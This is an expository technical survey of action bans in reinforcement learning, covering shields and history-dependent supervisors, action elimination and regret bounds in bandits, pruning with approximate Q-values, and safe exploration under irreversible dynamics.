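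A positive chance of trying an action in each episode also has to add up to infinitely many tries. It does if the behaviour policy is fixed and episodes keep ending, but coverage guarantees neither condition. Suppose that in the i-th episode the agent has a probability of 1/i of arriving in cell 1 by a route that leaves right open, and then a probability of 1/i of choosing right. The combined probability is 1/i², which shrinks too fast for infinitely many tries. Slowly fading exploration can therefore be enough when an action is always open, but can fail when the agent must also happen to arrive by a route that leaves the action open.

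The rule "after two ups in a row, only up is allowed" can produce an episode that never ends. It covers the grid, since the agent can reach every cell using only right and down and then take any action once. But an agent that picks its moves at random starts at least one episode in 16 with two ups, and then it pushes against the top border forever. Limiting the length of episodes fixes this, provided the limit is long enough for the routes that coverage relies on.

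The supervisor may also forbid every action. Chen notes that the agent then gets stuck and the episode ends early, without breaking the rule or finishing the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) avoids this with shields that look ahead. They use a rough model of the environment to keep the agent out of any situation from which every continuation could break the rule, so at least one safe action always remains.

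History-dependent bans don't help with the most dangerous actions. If stepping off a ledge wrecks the robot however it got there, a safe rule must forbid the step after every sequence that leads to the ledge, so it can't cover the environment. A rule that does cover the environment guarantees that the robot will eventually step off. History-dependent bans are useful when the harm comes from a combination of actions that are each acceptable in other circumstances.

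### A policy that breaks the rule it learned under

Chen's supervisor constrains the agent while it learns, but the aim is still to find the unrestricted optimum, which may break the rule. In the first grid, the shortest path from cell 12 to the goal is three moves right along the bottom row. Q-learning finds this path even though the agent never makes two of those moves in succession, because the agent tries each move separately and the update links the estimates.

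Only four of the 20 shortest paths from the start avoid moving right twice in a row. Every step has the same penalty of 1, so right and down are equally good in most cells, and the agent's path depends on how it breaks ties. An agent that prefers down moves down three times and then right three times, while one that prefers right starts by moving right three times, so both break the rule.

The designer could leave the supervisor on after training, but the agent may then no longer act well. For example, the agent that prefers down reaches cell 12 after three moves and goes right to 13, where the supervisor forbids another right. Its next-best estimate is for down, so it pushes against the border, goes right to 14, pushes down again and goes right to the goal, taking eight steps in total. The rule allows a six-step path, but the agent misses it because its estimates are calculated as if it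 could always choose its favourite action next.

Training an agent under a ban can't be assumed to teach it to follow the rule once the ban is lifted. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) forbade agents playing Atari games to move in the same direction four times in a row. Their program used an automaton to detect when an agent's first choice would break the rule, and substituted the agent's highest-ranked permitted action. When the ban was lifted for evaluation, agents trained under it broke the rule 14.6 times per 100 steps in Space Invaders, compared with 10.9 for agents that had never been under it. In Breakout, agents trained under the ban broke the rule 0.09 times per 100 steps, compared with 13.6 for the others. Quint and colleagues selected the settings for these runs by reward, so the figures don't show how well training could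 have instilled the rule.

### Why the learning method matters

Q-learning tolerates a history-dependent ban because each update uses only a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the environment is a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the reward and next state don't depend on the agent's route. The agent therefore learns the same thing from a right move in cell 1 whether it got there by a detour through cell 5 or a right move from cell 0. The supervisor only affects how often the agent tries each action in each state.

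The convergence theorem requires enough visits but doesn't otherwise restrict how the agent chooses its actions. As *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) notes, the visits may be arbitrary, so they needn't come from a policy that looks only at the current state. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends this to some environments whose dynamics depend on history, with a convergence result that requires a uniformity condition on the states but doesn't depend directly on the behaviour policy.

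If the aim is to find the unrestricted optimum under a history-dependent ban, the maximum in the update should exclude only the actions that are forbidden on every visit. Excluding whatever the supervisor forbids at that moment changes the problem. In the first grid, going right from cell 12 is the first move of a three-step route to the goal. With the stricter maximum, the estimate for that move converges to the value of a five-step route, because two extra moves have to come between the moves to the right.

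SARSA makes this change automatically, because after a right move the supervisor prevents the agent's next action from being another right. As exploration fades, SARSA also learns to treat the move from cell 12 as the start of a five-step route. This estimate is fair while the supervisor is present, but wrong for an agent that will later work without one.

The convergence proof by Singh and colleagues doesn't apply here because it requires the agent to become greedy in the limit, which an agent under a supervisor can't do if the action it values most is sometimes forbidden. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) still described that proof as the best result known for tabular SARSA for control. So there is no guarantee that an on-policy learner finds the unrestricted optimum under a history-dependent ban, even when the rule covers the environment.

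### Static relative to which state?

Some of the shields designed by Alshiekh and colleagues have a memory, although Chen's paper classes them as static and presents dependence on history as the main novelty of its own method. One example is a hot-water tank whose inflow valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each change. When the tank is half full and the valve is open, the shield forbids closing the valve one second after it opened but permits closing it a few seconds later. In another example, a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so whether it may wait there depends on how long it has already waited.

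This ban is dynamic in Chen's sense if "state" means only the water level and valve position, because the permitted actions then vary between visits to the same state. It is static if "state" also includes the shield's memory, because each combination of water level, valve position and memory always has the same permitted actions. This also holds for Chen's supervisor, which always permits the same actions in a given pair (h, s). Any ban based on a finite memory is static once the memory counts as part of the state.

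The word "static" does fit some shields. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that a shield needs no memory if its rule concerns only single moments, such as "never touch a wall", and the current state shows everything relevant in the shield's model. The shield then bans the same actions every time the environment is in a given state. Outside that survey, Quint and colleagues enforced rules during training about sequences of moves, four years before Chen's paper. They forbade four moves in one direction and "dithering", which in one dimension means going left, right, left, right or the reverse.

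Chen differs in using a single table of values over the environment's states, although the permitted actions depend on more than those states. When the agent tries right in cell 1 after an up move, it updates the same entry it would consult after a right move, so evidence gathered when an action is permitted carries over to when it is forbidden. Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner see the shield's memory as well as the environment's state. In their convergence argument, each combination of the two is a separate state, so the learner gathers no evidence about an action in states where it is forbidden and converges to the best policy that the shield permits.

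Whether carrying evidence over is a good idea depends on why the rule exists. It is harmless in the grids, where the result of a move to the right depends only on the cell. It is harmful in the faulty robot example, because the second of two right turns is more likely to cause a breakdown than the first. A table that stores one value for turning right at each spot can't represent this difference, so the agent would learn from safe first turns and apply the estimate to dangerous second turns. The optimum that Chen's method preserves is then the optimum for a robot with a working motor. This may be what the designer wants if a mechanic will fix the motor before the robot goes into service. If the fault is permanent, the state should include the last move. The ban then becomes static, and the unrestricted optimum accounts for the risk of breakdown.

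### Learning the best policy within the rule

If the rule will still apply after training, the sensible target is the best policy that obeys it. Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, use much the same method as Chen to look for that policy. An automaton tracks the sequence of actions, and a supervisor disables any action that would lead to a violation. Their example of such a rule is that a scheduler can't run the dryer before the washer.

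Raman and colleagues' method differs mainly in how it learns, because it keeps a separate table of Q-values for each memory state. After each action, the automaton moves to a new memory state, and the update uses the highest Q-value among the legal actions in that state's table. An agent trained this way can learn to move right in cell 13 after a down move and to take a different action there after a right move. Because its Q-values already account for the rule, it wouldn't walk down to cell 12 and then lose two steps on the bottom row.

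The extra tables are unnecessary if the rule looks back only one move, as in both of Chen's grids. The action just taken then determines the new memory state, so a single table with the stricter maximum gives the same values. A rule against four consecutive moves in one direction needs separate tables. A right move might be the first in a row or the third, and the agent can't go right again after the third, but a single table would average both cases in one entry. Separate tables avoid this, but the agent has more entries to fill, and experience under one memory state doesn't improve the estimates for another.

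Raman and colleagues also deal with events that a supervisor can't prevent. Chen assumes that the supervisor can disable any action, and names the removal of this assumption as a direction for later work. Supervisory control theory, the branch of engineering from which both papers borrow, divides events into controllable and uncontrollable ones. The division is still standard. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026), a supervisor has to leave every uncontrollable action enabled. Under this restriction, a supervisor can enforce a set K of desired sequences exactly if

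$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L(M) \subseteq \overline{K},$$

where K with a bar contains every sequence in K and every beginning of one, Σ_u is the set of uncontrollable events and L(M) is the set of sequences that can occur in the environment. In words, no uncontrollable event that could happen after an acceptable beginning may turn it into an unacceptable one.

Raman and colleagues illustrate the condition with two robots that pass items through a buffer with room for one. The first robot must deliver each item within five steps of picking it up. It might pick one up while the buffer is full, expecting the second robot to empty it in the next step. If the second robot then breaks down, which no supervisor can prevent, the first can't deliver on time, so the five-step rule fails the condition. The theory also gives the least restrictive replacement, which forbids the first robot from picking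 up an item unless the buffer is empty. A designer can do all this before training starts, but must again know which sequences are possible.

The experiment uses a robot that collects three items in a fixed order and returns to its starting point. The robot may not make a U-turn, defined as two consecutive turns in the same direction. It can accidentally drop the first item while carrying all three, and must then put down the other two and pick everything up again in order. It trained for 500,000 episodes of up to 60 steps, with the exploration rate ε falling from 0.25 to about 0.019. By the end it completed the task in about 95 per cent of episodes, and with exploration switched off it completed the task optimally every time.

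*Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (2021) connected supervisory control with reinforcement learning a year before Raman and colleagues published what they believed was the first work to do so. It also cites older papers that combine the two. Raman and colleagues' experiment shows that an agent can learn to act well within a rule about sequences. It has no unrestricted robot for comparison, so it gives no estimate of how many steps the ban on U-turns adds.

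Quint and colleagues compared unrestricted agents in three Atari games with agents that were subject to either the ban on dithering or the ban on repeated moves throughout training and evaluation. In the six combinations of game and ban, the restricted agents never broke the rules, and their average scores were close to those of the unrestricted agents. In Breakout, agents under the ban on repeated moves scored 302 on average and unrestricted agents scored 272, with a standard deviation of 43. In Seaquest, agents under the same ban scored lower than unrestricted agents, 1,927 against 2,250, but the standard deviations were 430 and 648. Results this noisy could easily hide a moderate loss, and neither group of agents is known to have come near the best possible score.

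## Bans based on estimates: how much evidence justifies removing an action

The agent or its designer can also ban actions by calculation, comparing the actions in a state and permanently removing any that appear worse than another. How safe this is depends mainly on whether the numbers compared are known facts about the environment or estimates from a limited number of tries.

### When the environment is known

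If the designer knows all the rewards and transition probabilities, the only task is to compute the best policy. In a large problem, the computation sweeps through the states many times, evaluating every action each time, so dropping suboptimal actions early saves time. James MacQueen's letter *A Test for Suboptimal Actions in Markovian Decision Problems* shows how to do this without removing an optimal action.

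The test needs a lower bound L(s) and an upper bound U(s) on the optimal value V*(s) of each state. It removes action a in state s if

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(s')] < L(s).$$

The left-hand side is the most the action could be worth, and the right-hand side is the least the state could be worth. An action that meets the condition therefore has a Q-value below V*(s) and can't be optimal. In the bridge problem, suppose the computation has shown only that s1 is worth between 8 and 12. The bridge is then worth between 7.2 and 10.8, so s0 is worth at least 7.2. The safe action is worth 1, so we can remove it before we know the bridge's exact value.

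MacQueen had already worked on the method that supplies the bounds in a 1965 paper, *A Modified Dynamic Programming Method for Markovian Decision Problems*. He tried the test on a standard problem in which a car owner repeatedly decides whether to keep the car or trade it for one of another age. By a conservative estimate, the test reduced the computation by 75 per cent.

Even when the environment is known, some tests remove actions only temporarily. *A Test for Nonoptimal Actions in Undiscounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* presents such a test for problems without a discount factor. The test drops an action for one or more stages, after which the action may return, and these returns stop as the computation converges.

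### Ten tries are not enough

A learning agent has to estimate its bounds from experience. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and several actions that give random rewards. Suppose there are two actions, which succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and each success is worth 1. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, so it tries each action 10 times and then permanently drops the one with fewer successes.

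Let X be the number of successes from the better action and Y the number from the worse one. The probability of dropping the better action is

$$P(X<Y) = \sum_{k=0}^{9} \binom{10}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{10-k}\,P(Y>k) \approx 0.248.$$

The agent discards the better action about one time in four. The two actions tie in another 16 per cent of cases, and if the agent broke ties at random, the chance of a wrong ban would rise to 33 per cent. After a wrong ban, the agent loses 0.1 successes per step on average for as long as it runs, or about 1,000 successes in 10,000 steps.

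Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of tries that is enough whatever the distribution of the rewards, provided they lie between 0 and 1. If p is an action's true average reward and p̂ is its average over n tries, then

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge w) \le 2e^{-2nw^2}.$$

If both averages are within 0.05 of the true rates, the agent ranks the two actions correctly. After n tries of each action, the chance that at least one average is further off is at most 4e^(−2n × 0.05²), which falls to 5 per cent at n = 877. About 880 tries of each action are therefore enough for the agent to be 95 per cent sure of its ranking at a single check fixed in advance.

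The figure of 877 tries per action is cautious. In this problem, about 120 tries of each action would reduce the chance of a wrong ban to 5 per cent, and 877 would reduce it to about one in 100,000. But calculating these chances requires knowing the success rates, and even the figure of 877 depends on knowing that the gap between the actions is 0.1.

### Action elimination

An agent that doesn't know the gap can keep checking and remove an action as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The difficulty is that a 5 per cent risk at each check adds up over many checks. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by demanding more confidence as the checks go on. Their procedure for a bandit with m actions is:

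1. Try every remaining action once, and let t be the number of rounds so far.
2. Compute the margin

$$\alpha_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(c\,m\,t^2/\delta)}{t}},$$

where δ is the failure probability the designer will accept and c is a constant greater than 4.

3. Remove every action whose average reward is at least 2α_t below the highest average.
4. Repeat until one action remains.

Because of the t², the risk allowed in round t shrinks at least as fast as 1/t², so the risks over all rounds add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average therefore stays within its margin in every round. When this happens, the best action's average can't fall 2α_t below another's, so the agent never removes the best action.

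With δ = 0.05 and c = 5, an observed gap of 0.1 between two actions passes the test only after about 9,400 tries of each. The proof would still work with a margin smaller by a factor of √2, which would reduce this to about 4,400. As the gap shrinks, the number of tries grows slightly faster than the inverse square of the gap, so actions that differ by 0.01 need more than 100 times as many tries as actions that differ by 0.1.

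An agent can remove actions much more aggressively if a nearly optimal action is good enough. Median elimination, which Even-Dar and colleagues also introduce, discards the half of the remaining actions with the lower estimates after each round. It may well discard the best action, but it limits how much worse the best remaining action can be. If the designer accepts a final action up to ε worse than the best, the first round may lose up to ε/4, and each later round may lose up to three-quarters of the previous round's allowance. These allowances add up to at most ε.

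The same idea works in a Markov decision process. The agent keeps two tables, one of upper estimates and one of lower estimates of the Q-values. The upper estimates start very high and the lower ones very low. After each step, the agent updates both in the style of Q-learning, adding a margin to the upper estimate and subtracting it from the lower one. It eliminates an action when the action's upper estimate falls below the highest lower estimate in that state. This is close to MacQueen's test, except that the bounds hold only with probability 1 − δ. Learning can stop once the two estimates are close enough for every remaining action.

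After k tries of an action, the margin that the updates have built up is

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(c\,k^2\,|S||A|/\delta)}{k}},$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and V_max is the largest possible total reward. Even-Dar and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated problems with 20 states, 50 actions and average rewards between 0 and 10. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and c = 5, the margin is about 16 after 1,000 tries of every action in every state, which already takes a million steps. After 20 million steps it is still about 4 on either side, which is large when the average immediate rewards differ by 10 at most.

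The method nevertheless did well in the experiments. In the random problems, it needed about 50 per cent fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning to reach the same precision when each action could lead to only three states, and about 40 per cent fewer when an action could lead to any state. It also learned faster on MacQueen's car problem. In a fourth test, which involved accepting or rejecting packets arriving at a queue with room for five, the method chose nearly optimal actions more often than ε-greedy Q-learning, with less variation over 15 runs.

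For the queue experiment, Even-Dar and colleagues changed the method that the theorem covers. They started the upper and lower estimates at similar values, allowed elimination only after an initial period of exploration, and kept to the theoretical margins only "up to constants". These changes made elimination fast enough to be useful, but the theorem no longer guaranteed the agent's failure probability. They considered large state spaces probably the most important direction for further work, and later researchers have trained neural networks to decide which actions to eliminate.

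### Why a good learner keeps trying the worse action

Even-Dar and colleagues want an agent that explores for a limited time and then commits to one choice. An agent that collects rewards throughout its life aims instead to keep its regret low. Regret is the total reward it loses, on average, by not taking the best action at every step.

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, found how often such an agent must try an inferior action. They consider agents that do well on every problem, in the sense that regret after n steps grows more slowly than n^a for every a > 0. The requirement has to cover every problem, because an agent that always takes the first action has no regret at all when that action happens to be the best. For rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that an agent of this kind must try an action with success rate p, when the best rate is q, at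 least about ln n / I(p,q) times on average as n grows, where

$$I(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, I is 0.0204, so the agent must try the worse action about 49 × ln n times. In a million steps, that is about 677 tries and 68 lost successes. The theorem describes the limit as n grows, so these figures are a guide rather than a strict minimum for any particular n.

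The proof compares the real problem with one in which the second action succeeds slightly more than 60 per cent of the time. After k tries, the second problem produces a record typical of a 50 per cent action with probability about e^(−kI). If the agent then gave up on the action, it would lose some reward at every remaining step, so its regret in the second problem would be roughly proportional to n × e^(−kI). To keep that regret from growing like a power of n, k has to reach about ln n / I. The agent can't tell which of the two problems it faces, so it must make this many tries in both.

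An agent that permanently removes actions at a fixed level of confidence can't meet Lai and Robbins's requirement. If it removes the better action with probability q, its regret grows by about 0.1 × q per step. With q = 0.05, it loses about 5,000 successes in a million steps. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, so the real q is usually far below the permitted δ, and the loss may take a very long time to become noticeable. But the loss still grows in proportion to n, while the unavoidable loss grows only with ln n.

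Lai and Robbins assume that, whatever the best action's success rate, another action might turn out to be slightly better. This assumption no longer holds if the agent knows in advance that no action can succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) show that an agent choosing between two actions can keep its regret below Δ + 16/Δ, however long it runs, if it knows the best average reward and the gap Δ. With a gap of 0.1, the limit is about 160 lost successes.

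### How long the ban will last

The right amount of evidence also depends on how many choices the agent will make after the ban. Suppose an agent choosing between the 0.6 and 0.5 actions tries each a fixed number of times, then bans the one with fewer successes. More tries make a wrong ban less likely, but each try of the worse action loses 0.1 successes on average. The table gives the average total loss, counting ties as correct decisions.

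| Tries of each action | Chance of a wrong ban | Loss over 10,000 steps | Loss over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.8% | 249 | 24,800 |
| 100 | 6.7% | 75 | 6,700 |
| 300 | 0.6% | 36 | 620 |
| 700 | 0.007% | 70 | 77 |

Of these options, 300 tries is best for the shorter run and 700 for the longer one. If the run length is known in advance, an agent can therefore make permanent bans and still have low regret, because its confidence level can be set to match.

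The agent in *UCB Revisited* (Auer and Ortner, 2011) removes actions without knowing the gap between the best action's mean reward and another's. It knows the total number of steps, T, and starts by guessing that the gap is 1. It tries each remaining action until it has tried it 2 ln(Tg²)/g² times in total, where g is the current guess, and removes an action if its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. Then it halves g and starts another round. The chance that a given inferior action causes the best one to be removed in a round is at most 2/(Tg²).

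With T = 1,000,000 and success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent usually removes the worse action in the fifth round, after trying it 4,235 times and losing about 420 successes. The chance of removing the better action during those five rounds is at most 0.07 per cent. That mistake would lose about 100,000 successes, so the risk of it adds at most 68 to the average loss. In a run 10 times as long, the mistake would lose 10 times as many successes, but the permitted chance of making it in each round would be 10 times smaller.

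If the agent doesn't know T, it has to guess that too. Auer and Ortner's agent first assumes that the run will last 2 steps. When those steps run out, it squares its guess and restarts the procedure with all the actions, so the next guesses are 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Its regret still grows only logarithmically, although the proven bound is several times larger than when T is known. But because each restart brings back every action, the bans are no longer permanent, and this is dynamic pruning.

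Upper-confidence-bound exploration, usually known as UCB, never removes an action at all. It developed from an idea in Lai and Robbins's paper. In the version that Auer and Ortner set out to improve, the agent tries each action once and then always takes the action with the highest value of

$$\hat r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where r̂_i is the average reward from action i, n_i is the number of times the agent has tried it and t is the number of the current step. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks when the agent tries the action and slowly grows while the agent neglects it.

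Suppose that after 10 tries each, the better action has succeeded 4 times and the worse one 6 times. An agent that now banned the action with fewer successes would permanently lose the better one. A UCB agent prefers the worse action at first. If that action then succeeds once and fails three times, its record is 7 out of 14 and its score is 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18. The better action's score is 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20, so the agent goes back to it.

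In a typical run of a million steps, this agent tries the worse action roughly 2,500 times and loses about 250 successes. Auer and Ortner's elimination method loses more in the same problem, although it has the better proven bound when actions are very close in value. A UCB agent also eventually retries any neglected action, because the action's bonus grows with ln t, which has no upper limit.

### When the environment changes

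All these guarantees assume that the success rates stay the same. If an eliminated action later becomes the best one, the agent can't find out. A UCB agent would eventually try the action again, but the gaps between tries grow over time, so it might react late.

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton demonstrated the problem with a maze that has only a long path to the goal until a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps. The long path stays as it was. Sutton compared three agents that learn a model of the maze and practise on it, with 10 imagined steps for every real one. All three had learned the long path by the time the shortcut opened, but only one found the shortcut.

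That agent, called Dyna-Q+, adds an exploration bonus of κ√n to the reward when it updates the value of an action, where n is the number of steps since it last tried the action in that state and κ is a small constant. The longer an action goes untried, the more attractive it becomes. The plain version, Dyna-Q, always took the action with the highest estimate, so its outdated model kept it from using the shortcut, just as a ban would have.

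Random exploration may not be enough here. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a course handout, reproduces a textbook account in which the plain agent also fails to find the shortcut, and even an ε-greedy agent is very unlikely to make enough exploratory moves in a row to reach it. More planning makes this worse, since the agent plans with a model in which the shortcut doesn't exist.

In another of Sutton's experiments, the short path closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. Both Dyna-Q agents found the new path after about 800 steps, because their usual route had stopped working and they had to look for another. An agent gets no such signal when an action it has abandoned improves. However, because the agent with the bonus kept exploring, it earned slightly less in the first 3,000 steps of the shortcut experiment, and Sutton noted that it would eventually fall behind the plain agent in a maze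 that never changes.

### Pruning with an approximate Q-function

A designer may have rough estimates of the Q-values before learning starts, perhaps from experience with a similar task. Abel and colleagues prove that this can be enough for safe pruning if the designer knows how large the errors might be. Let Q_H(s,a) be the designer's estimate, and suppose that it is within b of the true Q-value for every action in every state. The rule is to keep an action only if

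$$Q_H(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2b.$$

To see that this keeps the optimal action a*, let â be the action with the highest estimate. Then

$$Q_H(s,a^*) \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - b \ge Q^*(s,\hat a) - b \ge Q_H(s,\hat a) - 2b.$$

The first and last steps follow from the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step holds because no action has a higher true value than a*. The optimal action therefore always passes the test.

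The rule also limits how bad the surviving actions can be. If action a passes, then

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q_H(s,a) - b \ge Q_H(s,a^*) - 3b \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - 4b.$$

So no permitted action has a Q-value more than 4b below the best. Abel and colleagues then claim that the agent's policy is never worth more than 4b less than the optimal policy. This doesn't follow, because a Q-value is calculated as if the agent acts optimally after its first action. An agent that chooses an action 4b below the best at every step can lose up to 4b/(1 − γ) in total, by the same argument as for the general loss bound.

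A problem with one state refutes the claim. Suppose b = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and one action gives a reward of 1 at every step while the other gives 0.6. The Q-values are 10 and 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. Estimates of 9.9 and 9.7 are both within 0.1 of the true values and differ by exactly 2b, so the rule keeps both actions. An agent that always takes the worse action earns 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. This is 4, or 40b, less than the best policy earns, while the claimed limit on the loss is 0.4.

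The error doesn't affect the more important part of the result, that pruning keeps the optimal policy. The agent can still learn to choose the better action, and the correct bound limits how much it can lose before it does. The designer could instead skip learning and follow the action with the highest estimate in each state. An older result that Even-Dar and colleagues quote limits the loss from doing so to 2b/(1 − γ), but that loss could be permanent. The wider margin in Abel and colleagues' rule allows worse behaviour at first but keeps the best policy available.

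The value of b is hard to know. In the bridge problem, the true Q-values in s0 are 1 for the safe action and 9 for the bridge. If the designer estimates them at 6 and 4, the largest error is 5, and with b = 5 the rule keeps both actions. If the designer wrongly believed the estimates were accurate to within 0.5, they would ban the bridge, and the agent would lose 8 points in every episode.

Abel and colleagues' two experiments don't test this rule, because both based their bans on knowledge of the task, not on approximate Q-values. The first used Catcher, a simplified version of Pong. Catcher has no catastrophic actions of its own, so they added a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit. One group of agents could break the limit and receive the penalty, while a program blocked the other group from breaking it. Both groups used Trust Region Policy Optimization, a widely used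 policy-gradient method.

Over 16 trials, the blocked agents did much better at first. After 400,000 actions, the unrestricted agents had learned to avoid high speeds, and their average performance was close to the blocked agents'. However, their total return over the whole period was about five times worse. The ban therefore prevented the losses from learning about the penalty and had little effect on the final policy.

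In a small problem, the overseer can store each blocked state-action pair in a table and stop watching once the table contains every catastrophic action. Catcher has too many states for a table. For such problems, Abel and colleagues propose training a classifier on the overseer's decisions, and the program in the Catcher experiment was essentially a classifier trained in advance. A ban based on a classifier is also an estimate. To prevent every catastrophe, the classifier has to recognise every catastrophic action, including those in situations unlike its training data, and the agent meets new situations as its behaviour changes. The classifier also has to intervene early in some cases, since a fast car can't stop at the last moment. Abel and colleagues leave these problems to future work.

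The second experiment used pruning to speed up learning. A taxi on a 10 × 10 grid had to collect one passenger and deliver them to a destination. If the agent tried to drop the passenger off anywhere else, the program blocked the action, leaving the state unchanged and giving a reward of −0.01. Without this ban, the agent could leave the passenger in any of the 100 cells, which gives roughly 10,000 combinations of taxi and passenger positions. The ban reduced these to about 200 before delivery, because the passenger could only be at the starting point or in the taxi.

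The ban substantially increased the total reward of a Q-learning agent with ε = 0.2, and it helped R-MAX even more. R-MAX treats each action as giving the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it often enough. This makes the agent explore very thoroughly, so it gains a lot from having fewer states to visit. With the ban, it effectively solved the task after a few episodes. Dropping the only passenger in the wrong place can never shorten the trip, so the best policy remained available and the designer needed no statistical evidence to justify the ban.

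## Why exploring every action for ever can be worse than a ban

In a bandit problem, a bad choice costs the agent a little reward and leaves its next choice unchanged. A robot that rolls down a staircase may have no next choice. Suppose that a state offers four actions, one of which is fatal, and that the agent explores by the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. Even if it never prefers the fatal action, it picks that action at random with probability 0.1/4, or 2.5 per cent, on each visit. The probability that it does so at least once in 100 visits is

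$$1-(1-0.025)^{100}\approx 0.92.$$

Reducing exploration over time only postpones the accident. If the agent chooses at random with probability 1/i on the i-th visit, it takes the fatal action with probability 1/(4i). It then has a 26 per cent chance of surviving 100 visits and a 2.6 per cent chance of surviving a million. If it chooses at random with probability 1/i² instead, it has a 64 per cent chance of surviving for ever, but exploration that fades so quickly isn't persistent.

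No other schedule avoids the dilemma. If the agent takes the fatal action with probability p_i on the i-th visit, its chance of surviving for ever is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-p_i),$$

which is above zero only if the p_i add up to a finite number. Persistent exploration needs them to add up to infinity. A correct ban sets every p_i to zero and loses nothing, because the best policy doesn't use the fatal action either.

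### When mistakes are final

The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so it must always be able to return to earlier states. Many games and simulators make this possible by starting a new episode after every failure. Without such resets, the environment has to be ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. If the agent cannot recover from a failure, no behaviour can meet the theorem's condition, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer exploration to a ban.

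Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. A designer who bans one of them at random hides the best policy half the time. In the two versions of the bridge problem, an agent barred from crossing could never tell which version it was in. Here an unrestricted agent can find out which action was right, but only after it can no longer switch, so it does no better than an agent with a random ban.

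### Optimal in the limit, and ruined

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even a weak demand for optimality leads to this kind of trouble. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

$$V^*(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\to 0 \quad\text{with probability } 1.$$

Here h_t is everything that has happened before step t, V^π(h_t) is the value of the agent's policy from that point, and V*(h_t) is the best value achievable from there. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities, so it can be far more complicated than a Markov decision process. The demand is weak because the comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent at the bottom of a pit only has to do as well as is possible from there.

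The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or reaches a point after which it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with more than a vanishing probability. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because a person or an autopilot that has lost every means of self-destruction has lost most of its other abilities too, though they admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program.

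To see why the theorem holds, suppose the agent stops trying something after n attempts, although the opportunity keeps coming back. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the next attempt, then gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it would also stop in the second environment and fall permanently short of the best value. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try everything infinitely often. If some course of action destroys it with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows.

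Lai and Robbins's proof uses a similar comparison, but exploration in their bandit problem causes a slowly growing number of small losses, whereas here it may destroy the agent.

The disaster in the theorem could come after any length of time. The theorem also depends on requiring the agent to do well in every computable environment, including one where the thousandth jump off a roof earns high reward forever. A designer willing to dismiss such environments can build an agent that stops exploring. So the result is a good argument against this standard of optimality, but it doesn't show that every useful learner will meet disaster.

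Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that reasonably stops. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it never pays. The agent begins with a probability of 0.5 that action 1 never pays and 0.25 that it pays from the start. With γ = 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 for ever is worth 1, a single early test is worth at least

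$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5=0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never testing. But if a test at step 100 fails, the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103, and another test is worth at most 0.455. The agent then gives up on action 1 for good. In effect it has imposed a permanent ban on itself, and it will miss the better reward if action 1 starts paying at step 500.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

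An agent can still explore dangerous surroundings if it avoids moves it can't undo. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start with an agent that has beliefs about how its environment works and a home state s₀. At an unpredictable time T, someone recalls it. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Pr(\text{the agent gets from } S_T \text{ back to } s_0)\right]\ge\delta,$$

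where S_T is the agent's state at the recall and the average runs over both its beliefs and its possible routes. The same return policy has to serve for everything the agent thinks possible. If the agent knows that one of two paths leads home but not which, the trip doesn't count as safe.

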